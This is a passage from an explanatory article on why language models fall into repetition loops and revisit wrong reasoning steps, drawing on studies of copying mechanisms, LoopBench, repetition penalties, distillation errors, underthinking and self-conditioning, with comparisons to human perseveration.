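3. This raises the score of "Nacional", and the software picks it.
4. The same thing happens with "Autónoma", and so on to the end of the name.
5. The context now contains another copy, so next time there is more text to copy from, and all of it points to the same word.

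Copying like this is usually helpful. It lets a model keep a character's name consistent through a story or follow the format of examples in a prompt. But the steps above include no check on whether another copy would be useful.

Chen and Wang measured how strongly repeated text leads a model to continue the repetition. They gave eleven open models sentences repeated up to 200 times and recorded the probability *q* of each token that would continue the repetition. The log-odds, ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)), rose steeply over the first few copies and then mostly kept rising slowly. After 200 copies, the typical value ranged from 6 for Llama 3.2 3B to 18 for Gemma 2 9B. These values correspond to a chance of a different token of about 1 in 400 for Llama and 1 in 66 million for Gemma.

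A single different token can end a loop, so the probability that the loop continues is the product of the probabilities at every step. If a repeated sentence has ten tokens and each continues the loop with probability 0.99, the model completes another copy with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, and has about a 13% chance of producing 20 more copies in a row. If the probability for each token rises to 0.9975 (log-odds of 6), the chance of 20 more copies rises to about 61%.

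Nucleus sampling, the best-known remedy for falling into loops, can also make them impossible to leave. With *p* = 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.9 or more fills the whole set by itself, so the software can't draw any other. Chen and Wang call a sentence locked when this happens at every token. With this setting, between 71% and 100% of the repeated texts were locked at the end of the test, depending on the model. None were locked when the software drew from the full distribution.

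A loop can continue even when the model could still choose a token that would break it, though. When Chen and Wang lowered the temperature to 0.6 and discarded no tokens, Qwen3-4B still looped until it ran out of space in 53 of 360 structured outputs, compared with 59 under its usual settings.

### Switching repetition on and off

Researchers also alter a model's components to test whether they cause loops, because a rise in probability alongside a component's activity doesn't prove causation. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) identified induction heads by giving Llama 3.1 8B random strings that repeated four times. It then tested whether the model could tell patterned sequences such as XHXH from random ones. Switching off one of the model's 1,024 heads did little, but switching off the top three or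 more reduced the share of letter patterns it recognised by about 75 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that a few heads account for much of the model's ability to detect repetition, but removing them is a poor way to stop loops because it also damages the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt and sometimes garbles the output. Doan and colleagues had more success with *repetition neurons*, individual units that become more active when text starts to repeat. Switching off those in the model's middle layers reduced repetition and only slightly weakened pattern recognition.

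*Qwen-Scope* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many simpler features, to find features that stayed near zero in normal text and rose sharply when a loop began. Suppressing these features made Qwen3-8B repeat itself less, and amplifying them caused repetition in responses that had been fine. The same features were active when the model repeated a user's question on request or restated the options in a multiple-choice test. This suggests that the model uses some of the same mechanisms for useful repetition and for loops.

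Researchers can induce repetition more easily in some models than in others. In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025), activating repetition features had the most effect on GPT-2 small and less on the larger Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that repetition neurons were in similar layers to induction heads in Gemma 2B, but not clearly so in two other models. Induction heads are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

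Copying better explains why a loop continues than why it starts, since there must first be something to copy. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, got small Pythia models to produce the same repeated text from two kinds of prompt. One was ordinary writing that happened to lead to a loop under greedy decoding, and the other already contained two copies of the repeated phrase. Confidence was high from the start with the ordinary prompt, but started low and rose quickly with the other. Some attention heads contributed in both cases, but after the ordinary prompt they reached full strength only once the text contained two copies, so something else had started the repetition before copying took over.

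Experiments by Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that small parts of a model can contribute to repetition loops. The researchers changed such parts in four Gemma 4 models, as few as two neurons in the smallest. Loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 responses on prompts and random seeds that they had not used to choose the changes. But the neurons that seemed to matter differed from loop to loop, and for one of the four models the chosen edit did no better than random edits of the same size.

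When the two larger models had room to write more, many of their remaining failures changed form. One model wrote thousands of tokens about the title of a single episode of *The Wire*, including "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". With the repetition suppressed, the model still didn't know the title, so it kept proposing and rejecting answers in different words. Missing knowledge seems a plausible cause of the original loops too, although the experiments don't establish this.

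### LoopBench

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, studied how looping begins when models reason at length. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke looping, with 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi (moving a stack of disks between rods), puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning and logical paradoxes.

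The table gives the share of LoopBench responses that contained each of two kinds of loop. In *numerical loops*, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 digits in total, and in *statement loops*, whole sentences repeat. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the closed models at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical | Statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
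| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-8B before instruction tuning | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occurred at similar rates in all the open models in the table, but statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models. The two worst models are *distilled*, meaning they learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning. Pipis and colleagues trace such loops partly to errors in that learning.

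These rates are weak evidence of how often models loop in ordinary use, because Duan and colleagues chose tasks that cause loops. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the 7B model looped 6.7% of the time, and Claude and Gemini never did. Newer models have since replaced the versions of Claude and Gemini they tested.

The scoring may also count some correct answers as loops. One published LoopBench problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that follows the instructions must write 700 zeros, which is enough to count as a numerical loop. Duan and colleagues say they limited the precision to 500 digits to prevent this, but this problem exceeds that limit, and it is unclear how many others do.

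More randomness helped with statement loops, but much less with numerical ones. In the distilled 7B model, statement loops fell from 61.4% of responses at a temperature of 0.1 to 3.9% at 1.0, while numerical loops fell only from 30.6% to 14.9%. In Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops actually rose from 19.7% to 38.9%. (The settings also changed how many candidate tokens the software kept, so temperature may not deserve all the credit or blame.)

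### Ideas circle before words do

Duan and colleagues looked mainly at two models to see what changes when a loop begins. One measure was entropy, which describes how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

If a model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.01 bits. In normal reasoning, entropy went up and down from token to token, but it dropped almost to zero when the text began to repeat.

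The models' internal states also became nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Duan and colleagues compared the activity at the same word in successive cycles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. Deep into a loop, it was close to 1. This is partly expected, since the model is processing the same recent text each time, but it shows that nothing resembling growing impatience was building up inside the model to push it out of the loop.

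Attention probably helps keep the loop going. Duan and colleagues found that the models gave most of their attention to the start of the context and the most recent tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. This usually works well, but once the most recent tokens are all copies, the model mostly attends to copies. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the repetition features in *Qwen-Scope*, because Duan and colleagues observed the pattern but didn't alter it to see whether the loop would stop.

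They sorted the sentences in a response into 200 groups by the model's internal state while it wrote them, so sentences with similar content tended to fall into the same group. Their most useful finding for a comparison with people is that, in the statement loops they examined, the model began cycling through the same few groups well before it repeated a sentence word for word. At that stage, it was still using new wording to say that an assignment was invalid or that it should reread the problem.

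The repetition usually followed an impasse. In one example, twelve people make statements about one another, and the task is to work out who is lying. Qwen3-32B found two correct answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. But its reasoning then stated that a puzzle like this should have only one solution, so there must be a mistake. It tried another approach, reached the same two answers and wrote "I'm at a loss." It soon began repeating the whole paragraph, including the line about trying another approach.

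The model had solved the puzzle but kept working on it. Other LoopBench problems can't be solved. In one, the task is to find a route through a grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), changing one coordinate by 1 at each step. Apart from the start and finish, every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 is blocked. Each step changes the sum by 1, so a route can't get from a sum of 2 to a sum of 4 without passing through 3, and those points are blocked. A model that never reports that the problem is impossible can't make progress. Problems like this make impasses more common in LoopBench than in most real work.

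Words such as "wait" and "but" are a sign that a model is stuck. Duan and colleagues compared 50 responses that looped with 50 that didn't, and found that these words were most frequent just before the repetition began. They conclude that the words help to trigger loops by drawing the model's attention. But a stuck model would produce more of them anyway, so they could be a symptom rather than a cause.

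### Catching a loop early

If ideas circle before words do, software may be able to raise an alarm before the text repeats. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score *x* for how much the model's internal state resembled a loop. One high score may mean nothing, so they kept a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + x − r)

Here *r* is the average score in normal reasoning. Suppose *r* is 0.2 and three sentences score 0.5, 0.6 and −0.4. The total goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.1. The alarm sounds only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

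Across eight models, the method caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops before they started, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also wrongly flagged 24% to 34% of normal responses, which is a serious weakness when loops are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are going to loop, and the method catches 75% of those and wrongly flags 28% of the rest. It will flag about 304 responses, of which only about 38, or one in eight, would have looped.

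False alarms matter less if the response to them is mild. When Duan and colleagues detected a loop, they inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and give its answer. The distilled 7B model then finished its chain of thought in 80% of cases when they waited for the text to repeat, and in 88% when they acted on the early warning. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right. For a problem with no solution, an instruction to answer could turn a loop into a wrong answer.

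### Penalising repetition

The usual, cruder remedy is a *repetition penalty*, which lowers the scores of tokens already in the text before the software picks the next one. Duan and colleagues applied a mild penalty to all their open models, so the loop rates above were measured with it in place.

According to Chen and Wang, a presence penalty can fail to stop a loop because it subtracts the same amount however often a token has appeared. With nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9, subtracting 2 from the score of the loop's next token raises the probability that token needs for the loop to lock from 0.9 to about 0.985. A loop that has been running for a while easily exceeds that. A frequency penalty that counts every use in the context keeps growing. With this penalty, none of the texts in their tests was still locked at the end.

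A stronger penalty also discourages repetition that the text needs. Lazaridis and colleagues set a high penalty on Gemma 4 E4B and asked it for a program in the language Rust. Rust programs often use the command `writeln!`, but after using it a few times, the model switched to `writable!`, which doesn't exist. In 22 of 30 attempts, the code kept getting worse until it reached the length limit. The penalty also changed the wording of refusals, producing "I cannot help with thus".

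*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) presents a more selective method, DRY, which penalises a token only if it would extend a copy of earlier text. With the standard settings, if the copy is already *m* tokens long and *m* is at least 2, the penalty is

0.8 × 1.75^(m − 2)

DRY lowers the score of a token that would extend a repeated sequence, by about 4.3 points after five copied tokens and about 70 after ten. To protect formatting, it restarts its count of copied tokens after a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. JSON records and short lines contain so many of these marks that loops in them can escape a large penalty. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between one mark and the next.

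They closed the gap by also counting how many times the same continuation had occurred. Across 1,800 structured outputs, the number of loops fell from 167 to 34, and the number of outputs that ran to the length limit fell from 150 to zero. DRY also has drawbacks. It lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by between 2.5 and 14.2 points, since a derivation has to reuse its expressions. When users asked for text to be repeated exactly, success fell from over 90% to about 10%. Such drawbacks would be expected if useful and useless repetition share the same mechanism.

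### Repetition after brain injury

Some people also repeat words without meaning to. In palilalia, which can occur in Parkinson's disease or after a stroke, people repeat their own last word or phrase, often faster and more quietly each time. People with aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, sometimes name one picture correctly, then give the same name to the next ones. This error looks a lot like a model's list that ends in 41 entries for Volans. Neurologists count it as a form of perseveration, as they do continuing to sort cards by an old rule.

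People and language models may also repeat themselves in similar circumstances, when the right response is weak or missing. In 1998 Laurent Cohen and Stanislas Dehaene studied three patients with brain damage and proposed that an earlier word intrudes when the damage weakens the signal from the current picture, because the old word is still active and nothing stronger replaces it. Mahaut and Franzon describe research suggesting that language models fall back on repetition when they are uncertain what comes next, for instance because they lack a fact.

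In Cohen and Dehaene's patients, an earlier word became less likely to intrude as the patients saw more pictures, but in a text loop, the earlier copies stay in the context and each new one makes further repetition more likely. Healthy people tend to find it harder to keep repeating something the longer they do it. They get bored or tired, and a word they repeat aloud for half a minute can seem to lose its meaning.

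Other features of text loops have no known human counterpart. Human brain activity isn't known to return to nearly the same state through hundreds of cycles of speech. People also have no equivalent of nucleus sampling, which can leave a model with only one possible next word. A user can end a model's loop by deleting the last few sentences or changing the temperature setting, but neither is possible for a patient with palilalia.

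Before the words start repeating, a model's behaviour looks more like that of healthy people. Someone stuck on a proof may check the same step four times and describe the problem a little differently each time. D3 did something similar when he kept changing one function's return value. But he gave up after half an hour, whereas many of the models' loops ended only when they reached the length limit.

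## Why do reasoning models return to the same wrong step?

Copying explains how a loop continues, but not why the model first returns to an earlier step. Pipis and colleagues argue that reasoning models often go back because they haven't learned well enough how to make progress. Depending on what they failed to learn, they may repeat something true but useless or make the same mistake again.

### Two competition problems

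Both main examples come from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Researchers call the smaller model the *student* and the larger one the *teacher*.

The first example is the letter-sorting problem, in which the student had to find the probability that the last word contains G. It kept restating that each word is its pair of letters in alphabetical order. To make progress, it needed to notice that the last word can't contain G if any pair has both its letters after G, but it never did.

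Pipis and colleagues cut off a looping response just before its final loop and had the teacher and student models continue from there. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in all five continuations and the teacher in none. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

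The second problem asks how many eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once are divisible by 22. The student correctly worked out that the last digit must be even and that the digits in odd positions must add up to 18, as must those in even positions. It then set aside the last digit, E, but still required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18 instead of 18 − E. That gave a total of 36 for seven digits that really add up to 36 − E, so E had to be 0, which isn't one of the digits.

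The student identified the contradiction and started again from the divisibility rule. It derived 18 correctly, made the same mistake with E and reached the same contradiction, then repeated this sequence several more times. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake immediately in all five of its greedy continuations. The student, restarted from the same point, repeated the sequence two or three more times before finding the mistake.

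### How often models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME. These are the shares of responses that looped under greedy decoding in two of the model families:

| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
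| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B (teacher of the OpenThinker3 models) | 4% |

The percentages come from 20 responses to each problem, but greedy decoding gives nearly the same response each time, so the effective sample is about 60 problems. The gaps are large, though, and the same pattern appeared on graduate-level science questions.

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, however small the student was. The smaller OpenThinker3 model loops in 30% of its responses, while its teacher loops in 4%, so most of the student's looping must come from errors in what it learned.

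Models also usually loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest third of the problems and 13% at the easiest third. But Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text. Some loops therefore come from failing to stop, and being better at mathematics wouldn't prevent those.

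### When the right step is hard to recognise

In the first mechanism that Pipis and colleagues propose, the teacher at some point in a proof goes back and restates a known fact with probability *p*, and takes the right next step with probability 1 − *p*. (This *p* is unrelated to the chance of success in the rule for when to continue.) Restating a fact is easy to learn because it works much the same way in every proof, while the right next step depends on the proof. Suppose the student can't tell apart *n* equally common kinds of proof, each with its own right next step.

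The student then has to use the same probabilities for every proof. Let *q₀* be its probability of going back and *q_i* its probability of taking step *i*. Training pushes the student to give high probability to whatever the teacher wrote, which means making this average as small as possible:

loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σ_i ln q_i

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't reduce the loss. This requires the ratio of an option's weight in the formula to its probability to be the same for every option:

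p / q₀ = ((1 − p) / n) / q_i

The weights add up to 1 and so do the probabilities, so the ratio must be 1. Therefore

q₀ = p and q_i = (1 − p) / n

Going back keeps its full probability, while the student divides the probability of going forward among *n* candidates. The table shows the result for *p* = 0.3:

| Steps the student can't tell apart | Probability of each forward step | Probability of going back | Greedy choice |
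|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | forward |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | forward |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | back |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | back |

In every row, the student still assigns a total probability of 0.7 to going forward. But greedy decoding picks the single most likely option, and when there are three or more ways forward, none is more likely than going back. After going back, the student soon reaches the same point and faces the same choice.

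Pipis and colleagues call this *risk aversion*, but the name is slightly misleading. The student only matches how often each step appears in its training text, as closely as it can without information about which proof it is working on. Nothing in the calculation penalizes a wrong step or rewards a safe one.

### The star graph

In real mathematics, nobody can list all the possible next steps, so Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle in which they could. A *star graph* has a central junction with separate branches leading out of it. In their version, a single path leads from the start to the junction, and five branches of four steps each lead out from it. The model receives a scrambled list of all the connections and has to find a path from the start to a goal at the end of one branch.

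The only difficult step is at the junction, where the model has to work out which branch ends at the goal. Everywhere else there is just one way forward. Earlier research found that models trained to predict the next word struggle to learn which branch to take. Pipis and colleagues trained a model with 85 million parameters on two million example walks. At each point, the walks moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell the five branches apart should split the 0.7 equally, giving each branch a probability of 0.14 and the jump back 0.3, as in the last row of the table.

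Under greedy decoding, the trained model mostly bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, while picking a branch at random would have reached it in 20%. With branches shortened to two steps, the model learned to pick the right one, and looping almost disappeared. This fits the finding that real models loop more on harder problems.

These results come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, the models did not ignore the filler tokens that pad short examples to a standard length. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models. Some details changed, but the main conclusions held.

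The puzzle is far simpler than mathematics, and its designers chose how often the example walks jumped back. The puzzle shows that the mechanism can produce loops, but not how many of the loops in real models it explains. The letter-sorting example is consistent with this mechanism, since the student rarely produced an insight that the teacher found easily, but nobody has measured *p* or *n* for a real proof.

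### Making the same mistake again

In the divisibility problem, the student took a wrong step each time rather than avoiding the hard one. Pipis and colleagues propose a second mechanism for this. They changed the example walks so that no branch was better than another. At the junction, the walk took one of the five branches at random and followed it to the end. If the goal wasn't there, the walk returned to the start and took a random branch again.

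A perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, with small errors such as 0.22 for one branch and 0.19 for another. These errors did harm because they tended to persist between visits, so greedy decoding often picked the same branch again. The branch with the highest probability was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent. In an average puzzle, the model took its most-visited branch nearly 12 times, and it found the goal in only 44% of puzzles.

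Copying an earlier choice from the context can't fully explain why a model returns to the same wrong step. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never takes the second choice. Copying could still contribute, because a branch that ranks second on one visit may have ranked first, and so been chosen, on an earlier one.

Pipis and colleagues removed the problem by changing the example walks used in training. They lowered the probability of returning to a branch already tried by 0.1 and divided that 0.1 equally among the untried branches. After one failed attempt, the failed branch had a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four had 0.225. A model trained on these walks never repeated a branch under greedy decoding and always found the goal. Examples of reasoning seem able to teach a model to try something new after a failure, at least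 when the possible approaches are as easy to tell apart as these five branches.

The two mechanisms can also combine, which may be closest to what happened in the divisibility problem. In another version with ten branches, the example walks took the right branch half the time and otherwise chose among four of the nine wrong ones, giving each of those four a probability of 0.125. If the student can't tell the branches apart until it has tried one, then after a failed attempt it can recognise the failed branch as one the walks sometimes take, and it gives that branch 0.125. It spreads the other 0.875 over the nine branches it can't distinguish, about 0.097 each, so the failed branch becomes its most likely choice. Under greedy decoding, the trained model reached the goal in only 15% of these puzzles.

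Noticing a contradiction doesn't help much unless the model also finds its source. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model that avoids steps it has identified as wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, with two options at each. If the first step is wrong, all 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) ways to continue from it fail. A model that identifies the first step as the error rules them all out at once. If it always identifies a step in the second half instead, it is no more likely to get the first step right after a thousand failures than it was at the beginning.

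### What a higher temperature fixes

Raising the temperature is the standard remedy for looping, and the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both recommend it. It worked well for the second mechanism. When the five branches were equally good, sampling at a temperature of 1 broke up the repeated choices, and the trained model needed an average of 29.6 steps, about the same as the 29.9 in the walks it had learned from.

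It worked less well when the model couldn't recognise the right branch. Pipis and colleagues tested this with example walks that sometimes explored. At the junction, these walks took the right branch 50% of the time, a wrong branch 20% and the jump back 30%. At a temperature of 1, a perfect learner would need 24.6 steps on average, but the trained model took 67.4. It also ran out of space or went wrong in more than a quarter of puzzles.

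The difference is roughly what the first mechanism predicts. A perfect learner takes the right branch on half its visits to the junction, so it needs two visits on average. A model that can't tell the branches apart takes the right one on 14% of its visits, so it needs about seven on average if it chooses independently each time. Randomness lets the model leave the loop but doesn't help it identify the right branch.

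The OpenThinker3 models behaved similarly on real mathematics problems. At higher temperatures they mostly stopped looping, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher model's. A developer who only counts loops could easily think the problem was solved.

### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size on LoopBench. These findings conflict less than they appear to. The table shows Duan and colleagues' results for two model families at a temperature of 0.6, with loops of digits listed separately from loops of whole sentences.

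| Family and type of loop | 7B or 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, digits | 17.1% | 19.1% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, sentences | 44.9% | 37.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, digits | 18.9% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3, sentences | 10.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Sentence loops, which are closer to the two examples above, became rarer as models got larger in both families. At a temperature of 0.1, nearly all of the decline came between the smallest model and the 14B one. In Qwen3, digit loops became more common and roughly offset this decline, although some digit loops may be correct answers.

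The two studies also differ in ways that could hide an effect of model size. Only Duan and colleagues used a repetition penalty. Some LoopBench problems have no solution, so a larger model can't find a right step for them, although it could still do better by recognising that they are unsolvable.

The star graph is a cleaner test because its models differed only in size. On the version with short branches, a model with 12 layers never looped under greedy decoding. A model with two layers jumped from the junction back to the start about 10 times per puzzle, and one with a single layer about 53 times. The small models also assigned too high a probability to jumping back. The smallest model's average was 0.53, compared with 0.3 in the example walks.

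Wolf and colleagues measured the behaviour most directly, by counting how many failed attempts at the 2025 AIME repeatedly resumed from a step the model had already rejected. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of failed attempts by the 1.5B DeepSeek distilled model, 52% by the 7B model and 44% by the 14B model. With nucleus sampling, the figures were 48%, 38% and 28%. Because they counted only failures, the larger models' lower rates can't be just a result of solving more problems.

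Larger models probably return to rejected steps less often, at least within a family trained on the same data. Size predicts looping poorly across families. Under greedy decoding, QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its AIME responses, while the 32B DeepSeek distilled model looped in 37%.

### Dropping a good idea too soon

Reasoning models can also abandon a promising line of reasoning before following it through, which *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls *underthinking*. In one of the paper's examples, an early version of QwQ-32B began with an approach that could have solved the problem, but left it after 411 tokens. It tried 24 more ideas over the next 7,270 tokens and ended with a guess.

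On average, wrong answers contained about five times as many changes of approach as right ones, and more than three times as many tokens. Hard problems make both errors and changes of approach more likely, so this doesn't show that changing approach causes errors.

Wang and colleagues also report that over 70% of wrong answers contained at least one idea that could have led to the right answer. Two other models judged the ideas, and in a check, this method wrongly accepted about 18% of bad ideas. If a response contains ten bad ideas and the method errs on each independently, it has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. Such errors could therefore account for much of the 70%.

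Their experiment with a *switching penalty* is better evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each new idea, they subtracted 3 from the score of words such as "alternatively", which cuts the odds of choosing such a word about 20-fold. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for the early QwQ model, but only from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. When the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 not to give up on ideas halfway, its accuracy was 72.4%, no better than without the instruction. The test has only 30 problems, so the smaller differences may be noise.

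A penalty like this also discourages a model from leaving bad ideas. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found more underthinking on harder problems and in wrong answers, but stresses that changing approach is not a fault in itself. *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models to stay with promising lines of reasoning while still letting them drop others.

To discourage models from switching too early, researchers need to know which lines of reasoning were still promising. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles, where software can calculate whether an abandoned line could still have reached a solution. Among the steps that contained a switching word and that other researchers' methods would flag as underthinking, about half left a line that could no longer reach a solution. A penalty on those words would therefore suppress good decisions to switch about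 as often as bad ones.

In these puzzles, abandoning a viable hypothesis mostly wasted time. The typical detour took up about a fifth of the response, but it barely changed the odds of a wrong answer (by a factor of 1.07), because the model usually returned to the hypothesis or found another way to the answer. The gain from Wang and colleagues' penalty suggests a larger effect on accuracy, perhaps because their mathematics problems offered fewer alternative routes. Expert reviewers agreed with only 32% of the steps that the method in *ARBOR* flagged as underthinking.

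Abandoning a finished solution did more harm. Between a sixth and a third of the failed attempts in Li and colleagues' study had contained a correct solution at some point. *Know When to Stop* (2026) cites a related finding by Zhou and colleagues that in more than 67% of cases where longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model explicitly reconsidered its approach before abandoning it.

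The same model can abandon good lines of reasoning and return to bad ones. Qwen3-8B sometimes resumed work on a hypothesis it had already rejected, and in the large majority of these cases it had been right to reject it. Attempts in which it returned to a rejected hypothesis had about 40% higher odds of running out of space. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a similar tendency in DeepSeek-R1 to return to ways of framing a problem that it has already explored. Making such a model more or less persistent in general will therefore fix some errors and cause others. The model needs to get better at judging which lines of reasoning are worth continuing.

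### People who recheck what they know

Rechecking a step is often sensible for people who are stuck on a proof, even though it looks much like what the student did in the letter-sorting example. A check takes little effort and may find a slip that explains why the next step seems impossible. A second check of the same line is less useful than the first, and a fifth is mostly a way of staying busy. Qwen3-8B had little to gain from rechecking, since its verdict changed in fewer than 5% of cases when it verified a result again and nothing relevant had changed.

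The first mechanism may also apply to people. A person with five vague ideas and one familiar calculation may repeat the calculation because no single idea stands out. But people also have other reasons to recheck their work. They may distrust their memory, want to put off something unpleasant, or hope that an idea will come to them while they work.

A hint could help to separate these explanations. If the solver is stuck among five possible next steps, the hint could rule out three without revealing which of the other two is right. In the earlier calculation, this raises the probability of each remaining step from 0.14 to 0.35, which makes trying one of them better than going back. The hint should also help a person who had too many vague ideas. It should do less for someone who is rechecking to avoid the work, because the work is still there.

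The second mechanism resembles a person adding up a column of figures three times and making the same slip each time. The usual remedy is to ask somebody else, and this worked when the teacher took over the divisibility problem at the first contradiction. It failed later in the same response, when the student had found all three sets of three digits that add up to 17 but kept checking them. The teacher took over from that point five times under greedy decoding and got stuck in the same loop every time, perhaps partly because it had inherited a much longer stretch of repetitive reasoning.

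## Do a model's visible mistakes cause further mistakes?

A model that takes over a long stretch of repetitive reasoning can get stuck in it, as the teacher did in the divisibility problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes when their context already contains some. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a lack of either can't explain the errors.

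### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and states the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and 57.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Small error rates add up quickly. If a model gets each turn right with probability *a*, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after

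n = ln 0.5 / ln a

turns, which is about 69 turns when *a* is 0.99 and 14 when it is 0.95.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the total changes by the right amount from the previous turn, so one mistake doesn't make every later answer wrong. The decline could have come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up ones and controlled what share of them were wrong. All the histories were about equally long by turn 100, so length can't explain differences between them. After a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this further drop *self-conditioning*,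 meaning that a model becomes more likely to err because its context contains its own earlier errors.

Larger models stayed more accurate as the history grew longer. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were correct. But their accuracy still dropped as the researchers planted more errors in the history.

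Sinha and colleagues think this follows from how models learn. A column of sums full of mistakes probably came from a careless writer, so the next sum is more likely to be wrong too, and a model trained to predict text may continue the column with more mistakes. The same ability lets a model follow correct examples in a prompt. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which could explain why size doesn't help. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only the effect, not its mechanism.

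The paper contrasts models with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. It didn't test any people, though, and practice usually comes with feedback, which the models didn't get. A fairer comparison would give people a page of 99 totals, many of them wrong, and ask them to continue. Some would probably become careless, and others would start checking.

### Thinking, checking and forgetting

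Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewarded them for right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn more or less afresh.

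That last detail is hard to reconcile with the scoring. If a model computes the true total at turn 100 without using its wrong total from turn 99, the total changes by the wrong amount, which is an error under the definition above. So either these models did use the previous total, or the test compared their answers with the true total. The second possibility would weaken the main result, because a model that correctly added to a wrong total would be marked wrong because of an earlier mistake.

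Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step was not enough by itself to stop them doing worse after planted errors. Asking them to recheck the last total before continuing helped at first, but the checks used up their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.

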